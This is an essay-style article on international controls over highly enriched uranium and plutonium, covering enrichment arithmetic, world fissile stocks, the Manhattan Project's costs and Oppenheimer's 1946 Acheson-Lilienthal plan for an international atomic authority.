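# Controls on Nuclear Weapons Materials: Einstein, Oppenheimer and the Question of Who May Have Dangerous Technology

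## Why the material is the hard part of making a nuclear weapon

Controls on nuclear weapons materials are the treaties, inspections, export rules and guarded stores that governments use to try to limit who can obtain highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these materials. Neither can be mined in usable form, and producing either takes a kind of industrial plant few countries have built. As of 2026, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a tenth, South Africa, built some and later dismantled them.

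Controls on nuclear materials raise the political question of who, if anyone, should have the bomb. Since 1945 people have argued for an American monopoly, for a short, closed list of nuclear states and for one rule that binds every state. J. Robert Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein, the two physicists the public most associated with the bomb, wanted no nation to hold it on its own. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the first bombs, favoured an international agency that would own the dangerous plants. Einstein thought only a world government would be enough. The same dispute has since arisen over advanced artificial intelligence. Any scheme for controlling the bomb relies on the fact that most of the work in a bomb programme is making the nuclear material.

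### Fission, uranium and plutonium

Bombs like those of 1945 get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a suitable nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy, along with two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. A power reactor keeps this chain reaction at a steady rate, while in a weapon it grows so fast that the energy is released as an explosion. Later thermonuclear weapons also use fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but they need a fission explosion to start it. Very few substances can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Specialists call these fissile material, and in practice the term means highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

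Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Enrichment plants instead use a difference in mass of little more than 1% to raise the share of uranium-235. The appendix on fissile material in Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out the usual grades. Most power reactors use uranium with up to 5% uranium-235. Uranium below 20% counts as low-enriched, uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90%.

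The 20% line is a disputed convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats uranium enriched to less than 20% as unsuitable for direct use in a weapon, and most national rules follow the agency. But the same appendix cites studies which found that uranium enriched above 10% could make a practical weapon. The dispute matters more now because some designers of small reactors want fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%.

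The other route is plutonium, which forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Operators then have to separate the plutonium chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Chemical separation works here because plutonium and uranium are different elements. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90% of the isotope plutonium-239. Typical spent fuel from a power station yields a mixture with only 50–60%, but that mixture is also weapon-usable, so a store of plutonium is called "civilian" mainly because of what its owner intends to do with it.

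A state therefore needs either an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a reprocessing plant. American planners had to worry about these steps in 1946, when they divided atomic work into safe and dangerous activities.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% for a bomb is already done when it reaches the 5% used for electricity. A count of atoms shows why. The count here follows *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation.

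Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 993 are uranium-238 and 7 are uranium-235. An idealised enrichment plant keeps all 7 uranium-235 atoms and removes only uranium-238. To reach 5% uranium-235, it must remove 860 atoms, leaving 140, because 7 is 5% of 140. To reach 20%, it must remove another 105, leaving 35. Reaching weapon grade then requires removing only 27 more.

| Grade | Uranium-238 left | Uranium-235 left | Atoms removed in this step | Share of total effort |
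|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 993 | 7 | – | – |
| Power-reactor fuel, 5% | 133 | 7 | 860 | 70% |
| Threshold of highly enriched, 20% | 28 | 7 | 105 | 20% |
| Weapon grade, about 90% | 1 | 7 | 27 | 10% |

(Seven atoms in eight is strictly 87.5%; the count rounds.)

*The Uranium Enrichment Process* (Katz, 2023) splits the last step in two, removing 23 atoms and then 4. Once the 23 are gone, seven of the remaining twelve atoms are uranium-235, or 58%, which is close to the 60% to which Iran has enriched. Only four more of the original thousand atoms must then be removed to reach weapon grade.

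The last two columns of the table show that the first step removes 87% of all the atoms that have to go but takes only 70% of the effort. Each atom takes more effort to remove as the mixture grows richer, and the final 27 take about four and a half times as much effort each as the first 860. They take little effort in total because there are so few of them. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, shows the same pattern by weight in *Uranium Enrichment*. It calculates that one tonne of natural uranium might yield 120–130 kg of power-reactor fuel, 26 kg of typical research-reactor fuel or 5.6 kg of weapon-grade material. Seven-eighths of the original tonne has left the process by the time the uranium is fit for a power station.

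These percentages are round numbers, and they vary with how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste, since extracting more of it takes more work but less ore. The pattern holds despite this variation, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), likewise puts uranium enriched to 20% at about 90% of the way to weapon grade.

A state that holds a stock of uranium fuel enriched to 5% has already, and lawfully, done more than two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, and a state with a stock at 20% has done nine-tenths of it. Operators can also rearrange the same machines to produce either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, so having an enrichment plant does not show what its owner will use it for in five years.

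Scale makes this worse, because an enrichment plant too small to be commercially viable can still supply an arsenal. The industry measures a plant's capacity in separative work units, which combine the quantity of uranium with how far the plant separates it. One large power reactor needs about 140,000 units a year, so a country that wants nuclear electricity must build a large plant or buy abroad. Pakistan has made several tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. The appendix to Kristensen and Korda estimates capacity for only one Pakistani plant, Kahuta, which it puts at 30,000 to 45,000 units a year. That is less than a third of what one large reactor needs. North Korea's known plant is smaller still, at 8,000 to 16,000 units.

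The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, an American research group, estimated that in a world with 1,000 large reactors, 1% of the enrichment capacity needed to fuel them could make enough highly enriched uranium for at least 175 weapons a year (IEER, 2005). That 1% is the capacity needed for ten reactors, so the capacity needed for one could make enough for about 17 weapons a year.

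Few companies enrich uranium commercially. In 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association, four companies (Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano) had more than 99% of world capacity, and Rosatom alone had 44%. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* counted fourteen countries that had built enrichment plants and ten that had run civilian reprocessing plants. The fourteen do not include South Africa, which enriched uranium for its own bombs, so the true figure is at least fifteen.

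### How much a bomb takes, and how much there is

IAEA inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity to decide how much missing material would be serious. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because someone would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive, with an allowance for material lost in manufacture. These amounts are planning figures for inspections, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Counting potential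 bombs in significant quantities may therefore give too low a number. Moore adds that halving the IAEA's figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which the underfunded agency could not easily afford.

Even so, the world's stock is large. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, published the most recent estimate in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). It put the stock at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, not counting material inside reactors and spent fuel. Assuming the uranium is 90% enriched, as most of it is, these amount to roughly 45,000 and 71,000 significant quantities. Together they are enough for roughly ten times the estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads that existed in January 2026.

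About 1,100 of the 1,240 tonnes of uranium are in weapons or available for them, and Russia and the United States hold more than nine-tenths of the total. But 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium are not available for weapons, mostly because they come from civilian reprocessing. Britain has 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium, France 99.5 and Japan 44.4.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Only about 8 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium are under international safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to catch diversion to weapons. For plutonium the figure is 165 tonnes, counting some Russian material that the United States has a right to monitor. The margin of error on Russia's weapons uranium alone is 120 tonnes either way, or more than 4,000 significant quantities. Anyone who proposes to put all the world's material under common control would therefore start without a reliable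 total, though this uncertainty is not a sign that any material has gone missing.

A large civilian reprocessing plant could also separate enough plutonium for many bombs each year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation plays down the risk from power stations, because their spent fuel contains only about 1% plutonium and a bomb's worth would take "a very long time" to build up. That reasoning applies to fuel that nobody reprocesses, but not to a large reprocessing plant. Japan's plant at Rokkasho, which has yet to start regular operation, is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. One percent of that is 8 tonnes of plutonium, or a thousand significant quantities. Real plants often run far below capacity, but even a twentieth of that rate would yield fifty significant quantities a year.

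States can reverse enrichment by mixing highly enriched uranium with natural or slightly enriched uranium to make reactor fuel. Russia and the United States had eliminated about 680 tonnes this way by 2021, most of it Russian uranium that then fuelled American power stations. Nothing comparable has happened to weapons plutonium. The two countries agreed in 2000 to dispose of at least 34 tonnes each, but Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025, a few months after the United States ended its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium. France has said it will use material from weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary.

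### Material against knowledge

Popular accounts of the bomb dwell on the physicists. The budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, gives a different picture. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, broke down the roughly $1.9 billion that the project spent through the end of 1945:

| Site or item | Main purpose | Share of spending |
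|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw uranium, graphite and other supplies | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the weapons | 4% |
| Research and development | – | 4% |
| Government overhead | – | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the Hanford reactors | 1% |

Wellerstein writes that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that made fissile material. The three enrichment plants and Hanford alone account for 74%, and including the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge raises the share to 82%. By any of these counts, the material cost many times more than the laboratory where Oppenheimer worked. Nearly three-quarters of the project's total spending went on construction rather than operation.

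Oppenheimer agreed, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein uses the point to explain why Germany never came close to a weapon. Germany never moved from laboratory work to industrial production, although its physicists, despite their errors, were not hopelessly behind in their understanding.

But cost shares are imperfect evidence of which part of the work was hardest. The Americans were in a hurry and did not know which method would work, so they built three kinds of enrichment plant and the plutonium reactors at the same time. A later programme could save a great deal of money by choosing one route. Knowledge was also scarce during the war, and the people at Los Alamos could not be sure that a bomb was possible. Design was arguably cheap only because the United States had so many of the world's best physicists available.

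The US government tested something close to this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, named for the worry about which country would be next to get the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

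The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents, describes how the laboratory ran the experiment. The design had to have a "militarily significant" explosive yield, enough that a handful of weapons could change a small country's foreign relations. The three men could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but not anything secret. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert's reaction could give them a hint. In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they submitted a final design for a "hypothetical test". The laboratory concluded that it would have worked, with an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima's.

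The experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible weapon design, work that three young men could do part-time. A study attached to the report named plutonium production as the main expense of such a programme. The plant would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people.

James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who edited the experiment's final report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three had passed a strict selection and ranked in the top quarter of new American doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and nobody built the weapon they designed. Building a working weapon from a sound design takes practical skills that people learn from one another at the bench, and Frank thought this understanding was much harder to pass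 on than blueprints. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a state cannot rely on secrecy about design to keep others from getting the bomb. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, who would lack the workshops, and it does not show that manufacture is easy.

Making the material also takes knowledge, so the contrast between the two needs some care. Wellerstein notes that after the war the American government readily published the physics, which scientists everywhere more or less knew, but kept secret the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the production plants. By 2005 IEER judged that the ability to enrich uranium had become widespread. Working plants with trained staff and a supply of parts remain scarce. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. That seems right, but the barrier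 is an industrial one and may weaken as industry spreads.

### The states that have built the bomb

The table lists each state's first nuclear test and an estimate of the material the state had in weapons or available for them at the beginning of 2025. The tests are from Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, and the estimates are from the appendix to Kristensen and Korda.

| State | First test | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) |
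|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 361 | 38.4 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 672 | 88 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 22 | 3.2 |
| France | 1960 | 25 | 6 |
| China | 1964 | 14 | 2.9 |
| India | 1974 | none for weapons | 0.73 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| North Korea | 2006 | uncertain | 0.04 |
| Israel | none acknowledged; armed since the 1960s | 0.3 | 0.87 |

The first five are the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and all of them have stopped making material for weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea still produce plutonium. Outside experts believe Israel does too, though it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

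The bottom half of the table shows how little material a country needs to build nuclear weapons. North Korea has 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities, and probably several hundred kilograms or more of highly enriched uranium. That is a tiny fraction of world stocks, which run to hundreds of tonnes, but it has been enough to make North Korea a nuclear power.

Having material does not by itself make a state a nuclear power. Japan keeps 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, more than a thousand significant quantities, under IAEA safeguards and without a weapons programme. Specialists say a state is at the nuclear threshold when it has no bomb but could build one quickly. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, treats Iran as the best-known recent case. In a foreword to the study, former CIA deputy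 director Michael Morell adds Pakistan, Taiwan, South Korea and North Korea as earlier cases. Of those four, only Pakistan and North Korea went on to build the bomb, so whether a state that can make the material builds a weapon depends a good deal on political choice.

A few states have given up nuclear weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and by November 1996 they had transferred them all to Russia. South Africa is the only state to have built its own weapons and then dismantled them. It made a small arsenal in the 1980s, ended the programme in 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. But it kept some of the highly enriched uranium from the programme, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials still listed a stock of it in 2022. The IAEA continues to monitor this stock.

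## Oppenheimer's case: an international agency should own the dangerous steps

Oppenheimer's case starts from the fact that nobody can tell an owner's intentions from an enrichment plant. In 1946 he and four colleagues proposed that an international agency own all such plants, and even all uranium mines. Nations would keep the parts of atomic energy that nobody could readily use to make a weapon.

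### Bohr's appeals and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had come. Oppenheimer, who worked with him at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break up after the war and an arms race to follow. He believed that governments could control atomic energy only in what he called an open world, where everyone could see anything that might threaten the world's security. His immediate request was only that President Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, talk to Stalin early about a common responsibility for the bomb.

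Roosevelt encouraged Bohr, but Churchill did not. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. They also rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb, which Bohr had never proposed. He tried again in March 1945 with a memorandum warning that if America waited until rival programmes were well advanced, its approach would look like an attempt to coerce them. Roosevelt died a few weeks later, and Oppenheimer never found out whether Roosevelt had read the memorandum.

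Bohr took his case to the public in June 1950, after the first Soviet test. In *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he argued that only full mutual openness could guarantee common security, even though governments might also have to create international authorities.

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago also pressed for international control. In June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent the War Department the Franck Report. They argued that the American lead would last only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on control. They preferred to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site. They suggested that governments could control uranium ore by rationing it or accounting for it pound by pound. Oppenheimer's essay in The New York Review of Books credits the Chicago group with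 seeing where hope lay. But Oppenheimer thought that Bohr, who was "not very much for committees," differed from them in wanting statesmen to act early enough to change the problem itself.

### The board of consultants

The American plan nevertheless came from committees. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up one under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study safeguards. Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. The others were Oppenheimer and three businessmen from New Jersey Bell Telephone, the chemical company Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks, in March, they finished Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which most people call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

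Oppenheimer was the only one of the five who had helped design the bomb, and later writers give him most of the credit for the report. Common Dreams, a news site, calls him its chief author. The historian Richard Rhodes, in a lecture on the website of the Atomic Photographers Guild, says he guided the other four. Oppenheimer himself wrote in 1964 that, as a committee document and for its time, the report "was not too bad."

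The five held very different views at first. They expected to list the strengths and weaknesses of some alternatives without recommending any. Like almost everyone else who had thought about the subject, they began by trying to make inspection work.

### Why the board gave up on inspection

The board took its premises from a November 1945 declaration by the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada. The leaders held that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that some people disputed the second point, arguing that no other country could match the mass of American experience or had the industry to use it. The board replied that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and that a bomb requires much the same industry that countries want anyway to raise their standard of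 living. With so much at stake, other nations would have an overwhelming incentive to catch up.

The board expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that it seriously doubted any country besides Britain and Canada could carry out a bomb programme in five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb within three and a half years of that letter, so the board was right that the American monopoly would end and, if anything, overestimated how long it would last.

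The board unanimously rejected a treaty in which every nation would give up atomic weapons and admit inspectors, which was the obvious alternative if no monopoly could last. Most of the steps in peaceful and military atomic work are the same, so under a treaty that permitted one and forbade the other, inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its plutonium. They would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting because, as the board put it, nobody can look intelligently for a factory whose principle of operation he has never heard of.

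The board thought the human difficulties were worse. By one estimate, it would take 300 inspectors to have any real hope of catching diversion at a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant run by a national government. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and even students were working. Americans would probably find this as obnoxious as anyone. The board doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith, and expected it to attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads.

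Barnard and colleagues argued that even a nation that had signed such a treaty in good faith would have a strong motive to start a secret programme if it feared its rival was cheating. Lawful dual-purpose plants on both sides would sustain that fear. The whole case depends on this claim about rivalry. The figure of 300 inspectors is almost the only number in it, and the board did not explain how anyone had arrived at it. The board still held that inspection could work once something else had made the task manageable. This was a prediction about politics, and the work of the IAEA's inspectors has since tested it.

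### Making the plant itself the warning

Geology and ownership made the task of control smaller. The board pointed out that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only in a reactor that already contains uranium. Rich deposits of both occur in relatively few places. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, control would be vastly harder. The same reasoning applies to thermonuclear weapons, first tested in 1952, because they too depend on fission.

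Anyone making a bomb, on the board's analysis, has to solve three problems:

1. obtaining the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and in sufficient quantity;
3. turning these into a weapon.

The board called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three problems of making a bomb, or could with small alterations. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though mining alone cannot produce a bomb. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on all dangerous activities. Nations and companies could carry out the rest under light licensing.

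| Dangerous: the Authority alone | Safe: nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured material, with some supervision |
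| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

Under the board's plan, no nation would be allowed to mine uranium for any purpose, so an inspector who found a national mine would already have found a violation. Under an ordinary treaty, he would still have to discover where the ore was going. The board called such a mine a "red light", and the same term applied to a national reactor that made plutonium or any interference with one of the Authority's own plants. Other governments would be warned at the first step towards a bomb, without waiting for evidence of the owner's intentions, while the violator still had years of work ahead.

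The Authority would still send geologists into countries around the world to survey their uranium, and they would need a right to return as knowledge improved. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let the Authority in. But the board hoped that control of raw materials would make other large-scale inspection unnecessary.

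That hope depended on secret programmes being too big to hide, and the board was not quite consistent on this point. Early in the report it conceded that even a vast effort might be concealed, but later it held that a programme large enough to matter, running all the way from mine to bomb, "should be impossible to hide." The second statement fitted the plants of 1946, when the enrichment works at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The board wrote that this would quite probably always be true, though it was "not a law of nature." Pakistan later built up an arsenal with a much smaller plant. Control of ore would still have worked against such a plant, since it needs uranium, but detection would have depended much more on the mines.

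### An agency that does its own research

The board wanted the Authority to have laboratories as well as inspectors, partly because smaller plants might be possible. An agency that only policed others would soon fall behind them and fail to recognise a new route to the bomb. One that ran the world's reactors and looked for better methods would be the first to know. It could also choose methods that were easy to audit, and leave an ore deposit unmined if mining it would be hard to audit. Its engineers would learn more by visiting licensed power stations to give advice than formal inspectors could. The chance to build something new would also attract talented people who would not want a police job.

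More surprisingly, the Authority was to study atomic explosives. Oppenheimer defended this before a committee of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947, in testimony published as *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (1947). He did not think anyone could trust a security system if it left questions unanswered that physicists could settle by experiment. He had in mind one or two laboratories "poking around" on fundamentals, perhaps with a decade in which nobody had any ideas worth trying. He saw no peaceful reason to study better fuses or small gains in efficiency.

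In the same testimony he limited the Authority's research monopoly to explosives, reactor work that used large amounts of potentially explosive material, and possibly the use of fission products as poisons. He disagreed with the official American paper on one point. He saw little use in forbidding people to think about atomic bombs, and thought a ban should cover only work that required significant quantities of nuclear fuel. He considered a rule tied to the location of material enforceable "if anything is," because a competent agency would know where the fuel was.

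### Denaturing

Two entries in the safe column of the table depend on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element so that it can still fuel a reactor but no longer makes a good explosive. Ordinary chemistry cannot undo the mixing. Uranium-238 denatures uranium-235, and heavier isotopes such as plutonium-240 denature plutonium.

The board needed denaturing to leave nations a real share of atomic power. Its safe power stations, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, would burn denatured material supplied on lease. A government that seized the fuel would have to shut down the reactor, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, separate out the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The board estimated that the government would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. But the Authority's own reactors would have to make the fuel first. They would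 generate about as much power as the safe reactors, so roughly half of the world's atomic electricity would remain an international monopoly.

Barnard and colleagues had said that denatured material could not be made into effective explosives by any method then known unless the denaturant was removed, though future discoveries might change this. They could not give the technical facts, which were secret, and some readers concluded that science had found a way to make uranium harmless. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, then convened leading scientists from the project. On 9 April 1946 the Department of State (1946) released a clarification signed by twelve of them, including Oppenheimer.

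The twelve still expected denaturing to play "a helpful part" within the board's plan, but not to provide adequate safety on its own. To remove a denaturant, a nation would need a plant of the same general kind as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, some months would be enough. Nobody could therefore count on even a year's delay without good assurance that no such plant existed. The signatories also said that in some cases denatured material could still be used in a weapon, though a much less effective one. A year later Oppenheimer told the United Nations that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any American colleague could say how useful denaturants would be.

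Denaturing has held up much better for uranium than for plutonium. The IAEA applies the same idea to uranium by drawing a line at 20% enrichment. But plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel is weapon-usable despite its heavier isotopes, so leasing denatured plutonium to national power companies would have been much more dangerous than the board believed. Some of the uranium-238 in denatured uranium also turns into plutonium inside a reactor, a smaller drawback that the board passed over. The board did allow for being wrong, since it wanted the Authority to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous and expected it to move.

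### If a nation seizes a plant

Each of the Authority's plants would stand on some nation's soil, and that nation could send in its army. The board did not think the United Nations could stop this, because a guard would be "little more than a token."

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead relies on geography. The charter would spread mines, plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could immediately seize the plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small, hold them in denatured or dilute form where it could, and design its plants to pose as little danger as possible. With these precautions, the board estimated, a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable signal, and the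 other powers would have that time to respond.

Oppenheimer considered and rejected letting an international body hold actual bombs. In a lecture of May 1946, printed in *The Open Mind* (1955), he argued that nations would be tempted to seize such a stock because it would give them an almost immediate military advantage. Seizing a plant gives an advantage only much later, and the board relied on that difference.

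In today's terms, the plan would have deliberately put every major power at the nuclear threshold, about a year from a bomb and aware that the others were too. That would have been safer than a world of finished arsenals in one respect, because nobody could have launched a surprise atomic attack, and this was the main security the board claimed for its plan. It would not have prevented a race to build bombs once the arrangement had broken down. The balance also reassured mainly countries with plants. The board wrote that no major power would need to feel insecure, but did not explain what a small country without a plant should do if a neighbour seized one.

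### Giving up the secrets by stages

In 1946 all the plants were American, and so was most of the knowledge. The board wanted the United States to give up both gradually. Acheson's committee described four points at which information would pass to others:

| When | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| During talks at the United Nations | Enough theory for delegates to judge whether the plan would work |
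| When governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science, but not industrial know-how or bomb construction |
| When the Authority was ready to run plants | The technology of production |
| When it took up research on explosives, at the last stage | How to build the bomb |

Control over physical things would move in a similar order, from raw materials to production plants and finally to explosives.

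The board thought the United States would lose little if the talks failed after it had disclosed some of its secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped nation as much as a year on a five-year programme, and would make little difference to a slower one. A separate panel of scientists, including Oppenheimer, had also just sorted the project's secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually and those to keep unless there was effective international control. The first round of talks would need only about a third of the items in the second group and none from the third, so the United States would be disclosing early what its own experts advised it to disclose anyway.

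If the plan collapsed halfway, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would still be on American soil. The board emphasised this to reassure Americans, but the arrangement was less reassuring to other countries, which were to admit geologists and hand over control of their uranium first. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The board left that decision to the American government and the rest of the timetable to negotiation.

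Bohr was unhappy with the result for another reason. Oppenheimer wrote in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books that Bohr thought the board had not made the abolition of secrecy central enough. The board wrote that no atomic secrets would remain once the plan was in full operation, but Bohr wanted to begin with openness.

### World government, in one field

Oppenheimer put the political side of the plan more bluntly than the board had. In a 1946 lecture, he said that "international control of atomic energy" was a kind of code, because the real problem was preventing war. The Global Governance Forum, a group that promotes stronger international institutions, says he gave the lecture in Pittsburgh on 16 May. The New York Times Magazine published it in June.

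In the lecture, as he later reprinted it, Oppenheimer agreed with the advocates of world government on nearly everything. He agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government, and that without peace there would be atomic war. He also agreed that international control was incompatible with absolute national sovereignty and could not work if one country could veto it. But he doubted that nations could be persuaded to accept all this at once. Under the board's plan, they would accept it only for atomic energy, where there would be a world government with international law and no legal veto. He argued that nations can lose sovereignty through conquest or renounce part of it, and that under the plan they would renounce only as much as the Authority needed to do its work.

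Oppenheimer argued that international control should begin with atomic energy because the field was new, even though the bomb was the weapon nations would be most reluctant to give up. No industry had yet grown up around atomic energy and no country had long traditions of handling it, so there were fewer interests to overcome. It also had peaceful uses on which nations could work together. If they learned to do so, they would have a precedent for other fields.

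The weakness of this position is that Oppenheimer had already accepted that war between sovereign states would sooner or later bring atomic war. An agency that leaves those states otherwise sovereign can therefore only delay atomic war. Einstein made much the same objection when he argued for a general world government. Oppenheimer's position works only if international control of atomic energy leads to international control in other fields, which in 1946 was only a hope.

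Enforcement was a more immediate gap. The board had designed a system to warn of violations but left the response to governments. According to the Global Governance Forum, the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, objected to this. His revised version never took effect.

### Oppenheimer on why it failed

In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 1948, Oppenheimer wrote about the plan almost as if it were dead. He called Soviet non-cooperation a most essential part of the explanation for its failure, but he also wanted to know why the United States had failed at something so important to it.

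Part of his answer was that atomic energy had few peaceful benefits to offer at the time. Useful power was many years off, and research tools excited scientists but not hungry people in ruined cities. This counts against the board's reasoning, because the board had expected the benefits of atomic energy to help hold the system together.

He was harder on American conduct. He thought Washington had put so much effort into its own policy that it gave too little thought to influencing the Soviet leaders. It sent the matter to the United Nations, where delegates were poorly placed to handle questions of the highest policy, when heads of state should have discussed it. It asked for trust on atomic energy while denying that trust was possible on nearly anything else. Americans also longed, he wrote, for other nations to accept them gladly as the bomb's only owners, a wish "in bleak contradiction"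 to a plan for giving up sovereignty and secrecy.

Yet Oppenheimer found little evidence that better American behaviour would have succeeded. He said the plan had never assumed a cooperative Soviet Union, and that the hope had been for the offer itself to change Soviet policy. By 1948 he saw no proposal with any hope of success in the short term, but he still rejected the weaker treaty, a ban on the bomb with modest inspection. He conceded that it might have been enough with a less secretive rival, but he thought that with the Soviet Union it would increase suspicion and the United States would lose its lead. In his view, the original plan would have substance only if Soviet policy changed profoundly and American policy changed correspondingly.

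His next essay in Foreign Affairs, *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), hardly discussed the plan and described the proposals of 1946 as having been "very dead a long, long time." The United States had settled for staying ahead of the Soviet Union, and he doubted that this would help for long. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, working on perhaps half the scale the United States had reached four years earlier. In ten years the gap would be small comfort, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle," each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

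He now asked for more modest measures. He wanted the government to tell Americans roughly how many bombs there were and what they could do, which he believed the Soviet Union already knew. He also wanted it to discuss the subject frankly with its allies and build better defences against air attack. One American general at the time hoped at best to intercept 20 or 30 percent of an enemy force.

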